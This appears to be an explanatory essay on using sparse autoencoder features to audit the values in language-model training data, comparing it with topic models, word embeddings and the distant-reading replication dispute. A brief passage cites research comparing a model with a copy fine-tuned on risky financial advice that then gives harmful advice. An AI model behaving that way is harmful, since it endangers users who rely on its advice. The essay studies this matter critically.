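# Can the internal features of a language model show what values its training data contain?

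## What an audit of training data by model features claims

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developers first train it on a vast body of text, the pretraining corpus, and then on smaller sets of instructions, conversations and graded answers. Much of what the model can write about courage, theft, marriage or revenge comes from the corpus, so anyone who worries about a model's values has reason to ask what values its corpus contains.

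A feature-based audit is one proposed way to learn what values a model's training data contain. The auditor breaks a trained model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, called features, and picks out those that seem to concern moral and social attitudes. The auditor uses these to infer the normative content of the training text, meaning what it presents as good, bad, required or forbidden. These inferences can then guide filtering, the removal of documents from a corpus before the next model trains on it.

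### Why nobody reads the corpus, and few people see it

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta reported in 2024 that it had pretrained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion English words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need over 80,000 years to read them all. Random samples can easily miss rare genres. If a genre makes up one in 100,000 documents, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 90% chance of containing none of it, even though a corpus of ten billion documents would contain about 100,000 examples. Keyword searches can cover more documents, but they find only what someone thought to look for.

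Outsiders usually cannot sample a model's training data. Developers treat its composition as a trade secret, and copyright suits give them another reason not to disclose it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers annually, reported an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found that training data was among the subjects developers were most secretive about.

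Two laws now push companies towards disclosure. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that release a general-purpose model in Europe to publish a summary of its training content. The duty took effect in August 2025 and is enforceable from 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a company must name its main datasets, list the internet domains that make up the top 10% by amount of scraped content (smaller firms may list fewer), and describe the rest in general terms. It need not identify individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and it gives the total size only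 as one of three very broad ranges. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five such summaries, none from a major developer. Major developers have since published some, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, with complaints that many are vague or incomplete.

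California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data under twelve headings, including the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size, copyright status, collection period and any use of synthetic data (AGORA, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*). Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law as compelled speech. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, so the requirement still applies for now (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

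Neither law requires developers to describe the values expressed in their training texts. If a summary lists a certain forum as a source, a reader can read the forum but cannot tell which threads the developer kept after cleaning the data or how heavily they were weighted in training. California's law does require developers to say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. A developer that filtered for moral content would presumably have to disclose that, but could do so in one sentence.

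### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

As a model processes a passage, each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a large model, this vector has thousands of entries. A single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things rather than stand for one concept.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, starts from a different assumption, that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The model fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. If this is right, researchers can try to recover the directions with a second, much smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

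An SAE takes an activation x and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, its dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder computes a weight for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the weights:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

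Each dᵢ is a dictionary vector, the direction that belongs to feature i, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every feature in use, with a strength λ that the researchers choose, which pushes most weights to zero. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest weights for each input.

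Suppose, as a toy case, that activations have two entries, the constants are zero, and the dictionary holds three vectors of length 1, which also serve as the encoder's wᵢ: (1, 0) for theft, (0, 1) for courts and (−0.6, −0.8) for cooking. If the activation at the end of "The judge jailed the thief" is (3, 1), the encoder gives theft a weight of 3 and courts a weight of 1. For cooking it computes −2.6, which ReLU turns into zero. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) to 1 × (0, 1) and recovers (3, 1) exactly, and the loss is 4λ.

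Three concepts fit into two dimensions here because cooking seldom appears with the other two. When it does, the encoder recovers the wrong weights. For example, a sentence about a stolen ham, with theft and cooking both at strength 2, produces the activation (0.8, −1.6), from which the encoder recovers a weight of only 0.8 for each.

The penalty on features in use can also favour merging two features into one. A single dictionary vector pointing along (3, 1) would capture the sentence about the thief with one weight of about 3.16, for a penalty of 3.16λ instead of 4λ. If trials of thieves were common enough in the text, training could favour a dictionary that used one of its three places for "theft in court" instead of a more general feature. The features therefore depend on which combinations are frequent and how many places the dictionary has, and they may not be the ones a reader would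 choose. The loss also has no term for whether a text approves of what it describes, so a feature for theft can have a weight of 3 in both a sermon against stealing and a shoplifter's guide.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may leave as much as a third of it unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The model had already been trained further after pretraining, so its features may not all come from the pretraining corpus.

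### From a feature to a label

At this stage a feature is a direction and a weight, and researchers still have to work out what it is about. Since there are too many features to inspect by hand, they give most of the labelling to another language model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Position*. The labelling model receives texts on which the feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and names the concept that the strong ones share. To check the label, a language model marks which texts in a set contain that concept, and the researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values.

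Such checks have gone well for some features. Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features chosen for their clear meanings, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Where a feature fired strongly, the text matched its label. Weak activations matched less well. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. The researchers had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. An audit needs this measurement just as much, because if a feature for contempt towards the poor stays at zero in half the passages that express such contempt, a count of the passages where it fires will miss that half.

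Labels for attitudes are harder to judge than labels for bridges. Peng and colleagues reprint the label "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" from an SAE trained on congressional speeches. An auditor of values would want labels like this, but all seven sample passages printed with it contain either the word "action" or a form of the verb "do", and one only remarks that a way to raise something "would be to do something". A plainer label about acting and failing to act would fit the passages about as well.

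Simpler tools exist for categories that the auditor can name beforehand. One is a probe, a plain classifier trained on activations to detect such a category. Peng and colleagues report a test on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. They accept this result but argue that SAEs are valuable when nobody knows what to look for, because the dictionary lists candidate concepts that nobody had to think of first. Auditing is among the uses they suggest. This is the strongest argument for applying features to a corpus, since they could point a team to a problem, such as racial slurs, that it had not thought to search for.

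### Two older instruments

Scholars of literature and culture faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they had more books than anyone could read and computers that could count all the words in them. They use the term distant reading for studying literature or culture by computing over many texts instead of reading a few closely. Two of its tools are similar enough to SAEs to make the comparison useful.

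A topic model groups words in a corpus that tend to occur together. The best-known version, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. If a novel is 30% topic A and 70% topic B, the chance that a given word in it is "honour" is 0.3 times the word's probability in A plus 0.7 times its probability in B. The algorithm finds the topics and mixtures that would make the observed word counts likely. It ignores word order and does not name the topics. A scholar who sees "honour", "regiment", "flag" and "duty" at the top of a list might label the topic "patriotism" and plot its share of English fiction by decade, which turns a pattern of co-occurrence into a claim about how patriotic the novels were.

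Word embeddings represent each word as a vector learned from the words that occur near it. Words used in similar contexts tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the words are. Researchers noticed that these scores reflected social associations. If "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", and "engineer" is closer to "he" than to "she", the embeddings appear to record a stereotype, and embeddings trained on books from successive decades appear to record how it changed over time. Inferring prejudice in the source texts from these scores needs further justification. "Nurse" may be close to "she" because writers believed that nursing was women's work, or because most of the nurses they wrote about were women.

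### Four things that "the values in a corpus" can mean

If a corpus includes a manifesto with the sentence "The strong owe nothing to the weak" and a newspaper editorial that quotes the sentence to condemn it, which values does the corpus contain?

In the weakest sense, a corpus contains the values its texts mention. Both documents mention the idea that strength cancels obligation, and a search for the sentence will find both.

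The values in training data may instead mean the values that its writers endorse. The manifesto's writer endorses the sentence, while the editorial's writer quotes it but endorses something close to its opposite. The quoted words are identical, so only the context distinguishes the two, and the relevant context may be a paragraph away or a matter of tone. Endorsement is even harder to identify in fiction, since a novelist can give the line to a villain, or to a hero who soon learns that it is wrong.

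A claim about prevalence concerns how common a value is among the texts, and it depends on what one counts. If 900 websites reprint the editorial and one hosts the manifesto, 901 pages mention the idea but only one endorses it. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of each. Counting words instead of pages gives more weight to the longer document, and the proportions change again if a developer repeats some sources during training.

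Finally, an audit might claim to show which values a model trained on the corpus will act on. After seeing the manifesto's sentence 901 times, a model could complete it from memory and still advise a user to help a sick neighbour. Its advice depends on the rest of the corpus, the later training and the user's question. Templeton and colleagues similarly caution against reading much into the mere existence of a feature for, say, deception, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

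People who propose to filter a corpus for its values care mainly about how the model will behave. A feature most directly registers something in the text at hand, often little more than a mention. A feature-based audit therefore has to infer the model's behavior from what features register in the text.

### Two kinds of audit

In one kind of audit, the auditor has the corpus, runs its texts through a model, records which features fire on which documents, and studies the totals. Researchers have done this with novels, headlines and speeches. The model need not have trained on these texts, because the auditor uses its features only to describe them. When a result looks odd, the auditor can read the documents themselves. Like a book's index, the features can help the auditor find the relevant texts even if some features are faulty.

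The other kind of audit uses only the model, because the corpus is secret or lost. If the model has a feature for an attitude, the auditor concludes that the training text must have expressed that attitude, perhaps often. A feature for the Byzantine Empire in a general-purpose model shows that the training text mentioned the empire. It is much harder to infer how often the text mentioned it or whether the writers admired it, and the auditor can't check an odd answer against the documents.

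The two audits suit different people. A developer has the corpus and can check feature scores against it. A regulator or an academic often has only the model, and can extract its features only if the developer has released the weights, because extraction requires access to the activations. Someone who can only send questions to a commercial model can't do either audit on it. Filtering requires the documents themselves, so inference from a model alone can at most tell the owner of the corpus where to look.

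### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for filtering by features runs as follows.

1. The features are reproducible properties of the model. Another SAE, trained on the same activations from a different seed (the random starting point of a training run), would find much the same ones.
2. Their labels are right: a feature labelled "contempt for the weak" fires on contempt for the weak, and fires on most of it.
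3. The features respond to normative content. They separate the manifesto from the editorial, and don't simply light up at moral words.
4. They reflect what the corpus contains, in roughly the proportions in which the corpus contains it.
5. Acting on them, by removing the documents they flag, changes the next model's values as intended.

Therefore a developer may use features to decide what to filter.

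Each of the argument's five premises can fail even if the ones before it hold. A feature may reappear in every run and be mislabeled every time. A correct label may name a subject, such as slavery, without showing whether the writer approves of it. Features might distinguish condemnation from praise and still misstate how common each is, because a feature may not become more prominent when there is more text about its subject. Even an exact count of what the corpus contains would not show whether removing the cruel documents makes a model kinder or only more ignorant. Finding out requires experiments that filter the data and train a model on the remainder. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about one chance in three.

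Each of the last three premises also moves the argument from one of the four senses of "values in a corpus" to the next. The premise about responding to normative content moves it from values mentioned to values endorsed, the premise about reflecting the corpus moves it to values prevalent, and the premise about the next model moves it to values acted on. Each step needs its own evidence, although a phrase like "the model has learned toxic values from its data" can combine all three.

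Different audits rely on each premise to different degrees. An auditor who can see the corpus can tolerate unstable features as long as someone reads the documents they find, and can check proportions by drawing a sample. A developer who deletes every document above some score without reading it loses the check that reading provides. If the auditor can't see the corpus, the first four premises must hold, and there is no text to check them against.

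### Construct validity

Psychologists worked through a version of this problem seventy years ago. They can't measure anxiety or intelligence directly, and they have no agreed true value to check a questionnaire against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that to justify the claim that a test measures such an attribute, researchers have to spell out how the attribute relates to other things, some of them observable, and then check whether the test scores fit those relationships. For example, if anxious people should sweat more before an operation, people who score high on an anxiety test should sweat more too. If they don't, the test is wrong, the theory of anxiety is wrong, or the experiment went badly, and researchers have to do further work to find out which. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it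 is said to measure, and on this account researchers build the case for it from many such predictions.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea to computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many computational systems contain hidden measurements of things nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, and that a good deal of harm comes from a mismatch between the concept and how the system quantifies it. They distinguished validity from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give similar results, and divided validity into several parts that can be tested separately.

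Several of those parts apply to features with little change. Reliability corresponds to the premise about seeds. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other accepted measures of the same concept, so the documents that score high for contempt should match the ones that careful human readers pick out. Discriminant validity means that the measure doesn't pick up things it should not be measuring. The manifesto and the editorial can test this, since a feature for the endorsement of contempt should score high on the manifesto and low on the editorial. Jacobs and Wallach also included consequential validity, which concerns what happens once people act on the measurements. A filter based on a feature for cruelty might agree perfectly with human readers about where cruelty occurs and still delete survivors' testimony along with the manifestos.

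## Studies that read a corpus through a model's features

A feature-based audit is easiest to judge on a well-known corpus, because people can compare the features with the texts. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model only on English novels and tried to recover the novels' social themes from its features. They present this as a way to find hidden themes and biases in datasets too large for anyone to read.

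### Thirty-seven novels and eleven concepts

The corpus contains 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters, George Eliot and Elizabeth Gaskell. According to the model's public page, *GPT & Prejudice*, the corpus has 7.6 million tokens, and the model has eight layers and about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or roughly sixteen parameters per token. Mahran and Simbeck trained one SAE on each layer.

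To find out what the features were about, they assembled 665 prompts and labelled them with 11 concepts, such as male, marriage, love, duty and scandal. They ran the prompts through the model and kept only the features whose activation exceeded 5 on 5 to 150 of them. This filter removed features that fired too rarely to interpret or on almost anything.

They then scored how well each remaining feature detected a concept. One score, the difference in firing rates, is the share of the concept's prompts that make the feature fire minus the share of all other prompts that do. A feature that fires on half the marriage prompts and on 5% of the rest scores 0.45.

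The other score, average precision, depends on the order of the prompts when they are ranked by a feature's activation. Suppose three of ten prompts are about duty, and they rank first, fourth and tenth. The share of prompts about duty is 1/1 in the top one, 2/4 in the top four and 3/10 in all ten. Average precision is the mean of these shares, which is 0.6 here and would be 1 if the three duty prompts ranked first, second and third.

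Mean average precision ranged from 0.222 to 0.265, depending on the layer. The best single detector, for "male", reached 0.74. Mahran and Simbeck also mapped which concepts shared features and found that "gender", "family" and "marriage" formed a cluster. Results were weak for the concepts closest to values, as "duty" had only poor detectors and "scandal" had a single feature.

### How much of this chance would produce

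A feature that ranked the prompts at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of prompts that carry the label. Mahran and Simbeck describe the prompts as balanced across the concepts but do not give the counts. If each concept has about 60 prompts, 9% of the prompts carry a given label, and a random ranking would score 0.09 or 0.10.

However, each feature is assigned whichever of eleven concepts it detects best, so it has eleven chances to score well by luck. An earlier version of the study, on Austen's works alone, assigned a concept to a feature if at least four of the feature's ten strongest sentences shared that concept. With eleven concepts of equal size, a feature that fired at random would be assigned marriage less than 1% of the time, but it would be assigned at least one of the eleven about 10% of the time. The effect on average precision is smaller. By a rough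 calculation, the best of eleven random scores would be about 0.12 or 0.13.

The reported means are about twice that, so the features carry some information about the concepts, and chance can't plausibly explain a score of 0.74. But features with a mean score of 0.25 are poor detectors. If a feature with that score ranked prompts for marriage, about three-quarters of the prompts above a typical marriage prompt would be about something else.

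A more demanding test would compare the features with simple word counts. Sentences about men tend to contain "he", "his" and "Mr", so counting these words might identify the male prompts as well as the best feature does. Fewer words clearly signal duty, which may be why its detectors are weak. Mahran and Simbeck report no comparison with word counts and no random baseline, such as an SAE trained on an untrained model. They also report no repeated runs from different seeds, so the cluster of gender, family and marriage rests on a single run.

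### What would have counted against the reading

Mahran and Simbeck found that the link between love and marriage "remains weak", and they took this to match the outlook of a period in which people often married for money or security. That description of the period is reasonable, but many of these novels are courtship stories that end in a love match, so a strong link would have looked like confirmation too. The weak link could also be a result of noisy detectors, which will show weak links between most pairs of concepts.

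The Austen version has more of these interpretations. Marriage and wealth shared features, which the researchers took to reflect the mercenary marriages in Austen's novels. Class had almost no links, which they took to reflect her implicit treatment of class. Society, family and reputation were missing from the top detectors despite their prominence in the novels, and the researchers suggested that the model might encode such themes more diffusely. In the last layer, male had the most links of any concept, although Austen's novels centre on women, and the researchers concluded that masculinity might serve as an anchor for the model's other concepts. Each explanation could be right, but it is hard to think of a result that would have counted as a failure under this approach.

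In a fairer test, scholars of the period would write down beforehand which concepts should be linked and which should not. The links might also come from the prompts, since a prompt about a rich suitor mentions both marriage and money whatever the novels contain. To check this, the researchers could train a second model on very different books and run the same prompts through it. If the second model produced the same map, the map would reveal little about these 37 novels.

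The well-supported part of the result is that novels about courtship and households produce features for gender, family and marriage, which anyone who had read them would expect. Literary critics have long complained that computed findings are obvious, but the complaint is weaker here, because a method has to recover the obvious before anyone trusts it with a corpus they haven't read. However, the study didn't test whether the method can find something its users did not expect, because the researchers chose all eleven concepts themselves.

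### Comparing two sets of documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, start without a list of concepts. They use Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only to read the documents, with an SAE of 65,536 features that Goodfire trained on chatbot conversations. For each document, they record each feature's highest activation on any token. This turns the document into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, each with a label.

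Their main tool, dataset diffing, compares two sets of documents in four steps:

1. For each feature, compute the share of documents in each set on which it fires at least once, and subtract one share from the other. If a feature for hedging fires on 300 of 1,000 answers from one chatbot and on 120 of 1,000 from another, the difference is 18 percentage points.
2. Keep up to 200 features with the largest differences, and have a language model relabel each one.
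3. Have a language model condense these labels into at most ten hypotheses, such as "answers in the first set ask more clarifying questions".
4. Have another language model, the judge, read every document and mark whether it has the property.

The final frequencies therefore come from the judge's marks, and the activations only suggest what to look for. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a 2026 analysis of Reddit posts, also uses features to follow a corpus over time, averaging each feature's activation over each day's posts. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) derive the SAE's training objective from a kind of topic model, which implies that features are themes in the text more than controls for steering a model.

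Jiang and colleagues first tried diffing on datasets whose differences they knew. One contained film descriptions sorted by genre, and the other contained chatbot answers that a language model had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for anything else. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. Some matches were loose. For an "organized" tone, the top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content.

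Researchers also searched for pairs of features that fire on the same documents more often than chance predicts. When they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary documents, the method found the combinations. A language model given the whole collection found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the documents. On 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language fired together with features for race, gender and religion. These pairings could help an auditor, although an offensive comment that mentions religion may be attacking believers or may be a believer's attack on someone else.

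The most convincing result for auditing concerns Tulu-3, an open model with public fine-tuning data. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for maths, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts occurred together with a feature for hope in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to produce the sentence, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes for coding questions. A sister model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, never produced it. The language-model baseline had missed the pattern in the data. The learned behaviour, however, was a verbal tic with no moral content.

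Features were less effective at finding content closer to values. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 documents from the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, and compared features with a search that used ordinary text embeddings and a language model to expand the query. Features were much better at finding texts in question-and-answer form (average precision 0.945 against 0.513), but much worse at finding angry or hostile language (0.176 against 0.462) and sexually explicit text (0.063 against 0.436). The feature that best matched the query about angry language had a label about hostile actions, so it probably responded more to fights than to tone. Goodfire had also removed many harmful features before releasing the dictionary of features, including ones that an auditor of values would especially want.

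### Features against plainer methods

An alternative to using features is to ask a language model to compare the documents directly. Jiang and colleagues built two such baselines, which note the differences between each pair of documents and then summarize or cluster the notes. To compare several chatbots with their rivals, the feature method used 3.5 million tokens, while the baselines used 25.3 million and 27.5 million. The difference is largest when an analyst compares many datasets, because each document's features need computing only once. In comparisons between just two models, the baselines used closer to twice as many tokens as the feature method.

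The features and the language models differ less in results than in cost. In the tests with known differences, GPT-5 with a simple prompt scored 0.90 on films and 0.78 on tones, beating the features on one dataset and nearly matching them on the other. In comparisons of several chatbots, the features yielded hypotheses that held up more often and covered more of what was distinctive, though the language models did about as well or slightly better when there were only two chatbots.

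In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model baseline and found that it roughly matched the features on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. They also object to Jiang and colleagues' main score, the difference in frequency based on the judge's marks, because it mixes how common a behaviour is with how reliably it separates two models. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases, always from model A, produces the same 10-point gap as one that appears in every case and comes from model A 55% of the time.

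The two methods also produced different descriptions of the same differences. Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a copy that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The language-model method's description was that the copy gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. One feature-based hypothesis was that the copy used more connecting words, like "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harm. An auditor of values needs the first kind of description. The second is closer to what activates the features, but would be a poor rule for deciding what to delete. Kempf and colleagues conclude that neither method has been stress-tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

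Features performed better in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied transcripts of a model learning to play the board game Diplomacy. The researchers drew hypotheses about how its play changed during training from three sources: single features, groups of related features, and summaries by language models. Three developers of the training environment rated the hypotheses without knowing their sources and judged the summaries the most helpful. The researchers then tested whether each hypothesis helped a language model tell early transcripts from late ones. They report that 26 of 29 hypotheses from grouped features did, compared with 9 of 20 from single features and 3 of 14 from summaries. The developers had preferred the hypotheses that helped least often, which is a reason to be wary of any audit supported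 mainly by its findings making sense to experts. Much of the support for the readings of Austen is of this kind.

### Discovering a concept and acting on it

This mixed record fits the view of Peng and colleagues that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. When researchers choose the concept in advance, SAEs have done worse than simpler methods at both detecting it and steering a model towards it. Peng and colleagues suggest that detection suffers because an SAE's reconstruction of an activation loses some of the original information. They count work by Movva and colleagues as a success. In that work, SAE features identified what predicts the popularity of news headlines and yielded more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting.

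In work closer to an audit of values, Movva and colleagues also used features to examine records of which chatbot answers people preferred. Developers use this kind of data to train models after pretraining. The features showed that people often chose toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasized environmental sustainability, a tendency few auditors would have thought to check for.

Once a feature has suggested a concept, a researcher can define the concept in words and have people or a language model mark the documents for it directly. Peng and colleagues write that, at that point, "the activations are no longer needed". This limits the harm an unreliable feature can do. If a feature labelled "contempt for the poor" fires on any mention of poverty, the researcher will see the mistake from the direct marks before anyone deletes a document. Mahran and Simbeck could have checked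 their features by marking the 37 novels for love, marriage and duty.

The argument for filtering treats two uses of features in an audit as one. Using features to suggest what to look for is discovery, while deleting every document above some feature score is acting on a known concept, which is where SAEs have done worst. A developer who wants to delete something can already name it, and so can train an ordinary classifier on a few thousand labeled documents and measure its errors. Peng and colleagues allow that features may still compete on known concepts where cost matters, as it does with trillions of tokens, but a developer would have to show that for the concept in question.

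Checking the suggestions catches false alarms but not omissions. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their test with a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 features, they recovered none of the planted combinations. None of its feature labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic", so the labels gave no reason to look for Croatian. Similarly, an auditor who finds no feature for some form of cruelty can't conclude that the corpus is free of it.

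## Distant reading: the dispute over method and the findings that failed

In 2019 literary scholars argued over whether patterns that a computer finds in novels can support conclusions about culture. The dispute began with *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (2019) by Nan Z. Da, who taught literature at the University of Notre Dame. Da reviewed about fourteen published studies, reran parts of eight and concluded that the approach was failing. Da argued that the studies failed as statistics, while earlier critics had mostly complained that numbers can't produce humanistic meaning, as Underwood (2020) points out in *Critical Response II. The Theoretical Divide Driving Debates about Computation*.

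### Da's dilemma

Da wrote that in this kind of work "what is robust is obvious (in the empirical sense)", while "what is not obvious is not robust". A robust result survives reasonable changes to the method, such as leaving out a few books or ignoring a different list of common words. For example, a finding that war novels use the word "soldier" more than courtship novels do would survive any sensible change, but it is obvious without a program. A finding that war novels grew more sceptical of duty after 1870 would be new, but it might disappear if someone left out ten of the novels.

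Her wording is more cautious than the essay's reputation suggests. She described the field "as it stands" and called the problem "not easily overcome" rather than impossible. Elsewhere in the essay she went further. Jannidis (2019), in *On the perceived complexity of literature*, quotes her as dividing the papers she studied into those that showed nothing statistically and those whose results were wrong. That division excludes results that are robust but obvious.

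### What she reran

Ted Underwood, a literary scholar at the University of Illinois, had trained classifiers to recognise genres by their word frequencies. He tested how consistent each genre was over time, and found that detective fiction was more coherent than the gothic novel. Da objected that he should have compared each period's detective novels with other books from the same period. Underwood replied that he had, and that his article and public code made this clear. His reply appeared in *Computational Literary Studies* (2019), an online forum that Critical Inquiry opened within three weeks of publishing Da's essay. Da conceded the point in the same forum. She also withdrew a sentence that misexplained the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which means that a test will report a difference 5% of the time when there is none. Her remaining objection was that Underwood's study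 in effect defined a genre by the steadiness of 10,000 common words, so it couldn't refute theories about genres in some other sense.

Da also criticized a study by Matthew Jockers and Gabi Kirilloff of the verbs that novelists attach to "he" and "she". She said that they had presented a null result as a finding and had not corrected for the number of verbs they tested. Such a correction matters because if a study tests 200 verbs at the 5% threshold, about ten will pass by chance even when the novelists treat men and women identically. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each verb would have to pass at 0.025%. The historian Ben Schmidt reports in *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique* (2019) that Da called for the correction without running it, and that when he ran a closely related correction, 81% of the words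 still passed. Da's own table had its columns reversed, so "she killed" and "he wept" appeared as the stereotypes.

A statistically significant difference can still be small or dull, because even tiny differences become significant in a large enough collection. The finding that women weep more than men in nineteenth-century novels is robust, but many readers would call it obvious. It therefore fits the half of Da's dilemma in which robust results are obvious fairly well, although she classed the study as having no result.

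Her re-analysis of a topic model has held up better. Underwood and Andrew Goldstone had modelled decades of scholarly articles to trace how literary studies changed. Da reran the model after removing 1% of the documents and got different topics. Underwood answered that variation between runs is a basic premise of the method, which scholars use mostly for exploration. He and Goldstone had already reported, in *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us*, that their separate models of one journal overlapped in places and diverged in others. Schmidt added that Da had used a different algorithm and apparently hadn't tuned it, so these choices may have caused some of the change. He also said she had given it the wrong kind of word weights, but withdrew the charge when Goldstone corrected him. Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues also list the removal of documents among the causes of unstable topics,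 so the instability isn't only a result of her software.

The re-analysis most useful to someone auditing features concerns a classifier that Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So built to tell English-language haiku from other poems. Da tested it on English translations of Chinese poetry and Japanese poetry older than the haiku, and reported that it classified them as haiku. Long and So said her choice of Chinese couplets "smacks of Orientalism" because it ignored the history of the form, which they had discussed for more than twelve pages. Da replied that the classifier relied on overlapping keywords and could distinguish haiku only from poems quite unlike them.

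Both sides have a point, because a classifier can sort the poems it was built for and still have learned little more than "short poem with the right images". That is enough for a scholar who only needs to separate two known sets of poems, but anyone who says the classifier has captured what a haiku is needs a test like Da's. A similar test for a contempt feature would be to try it on an editorial that quotes contempt in order to condemn it.

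### What survives of her case

Da made enough mistakes of her own to weaken her authority. Andrew Piper, another of her targets, listed several in the Critical Inquiry forum. She had credited a statistics textbook to the wrong author and calculated that reading 15,000 novels in a year would take 1,000 people, when the correct number was 1,250. She had also attributed a theory about Christopher Marlowe to two scholars who had not proposed it, and she apologised for this.

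Her sample was a bigger problem. Piper compared it with that of the Open Science Collaboration, a project that retested psychology findings and drew 100 studies from three journals in a single year. Da said she chose papers for their prominence, their representativeness and their authors' willingness to share data. Jannidis notes that a bibliography of the field has more than 3,400 entries, which her eight replications can't represent. Herrmann, Bories and colleagues (2019), in *Response by the Special Interest Group on Digital Literary Stylistics*, complained that she had passed over work from Europe, South America, Australia, Africa and Asia. They also pointed to scholars who annotate texts by hand or study each word in its context, whose work is hard to reconcile with her picture of a field that only counts words.

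Jannidis makes a more basic objection. Even if every study in her sample were flawed, that would not show that quantitative methods can't work on literature, because an error in one calculation is no evidence about the calculations other people might do. He adds that her own errors don't refute her either, but his objection does defeat her general claim about quantitative methods. Underwood observes that her quantitative argument persuaded only one of the eight scholars in the forum, though this is weak evidence either way because the eight include people she had criticised.

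Her demand for robustness still stands, and her opponents mostly share it. Herrmann and colleagues endorsed replication as one of their group's main tasks. Schöch, van Dalen-Oskam and colleagues wrote in *Replication and Computational Literary Studies* (2020) that the responses had countered several of her key claims, but that the value of replication had been obscured in the process.

Da (2020), in *Critical Response III. On EDA, Complexity, and Redundancy*, also objects to numbers that stand in for character, metaphor or complexity without measuring them well, and this objection holds up. Jannidis answers that an indicator need not represent everything about the thing it indicates. Doctors do learn about blood pressure from oscillations in a cuff, but they trust the readings because researchers have compared them with other measurements of the same pressure. Someone who counts words about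 honour to measure patriotism has to compare the counts with other measures of patriotism before relying on them.

Da also worried about weak arguments that nobody can disprove. Mahran and Simbeck's readings of Austen are a good example, because they readily explain both strong and weak links between features.

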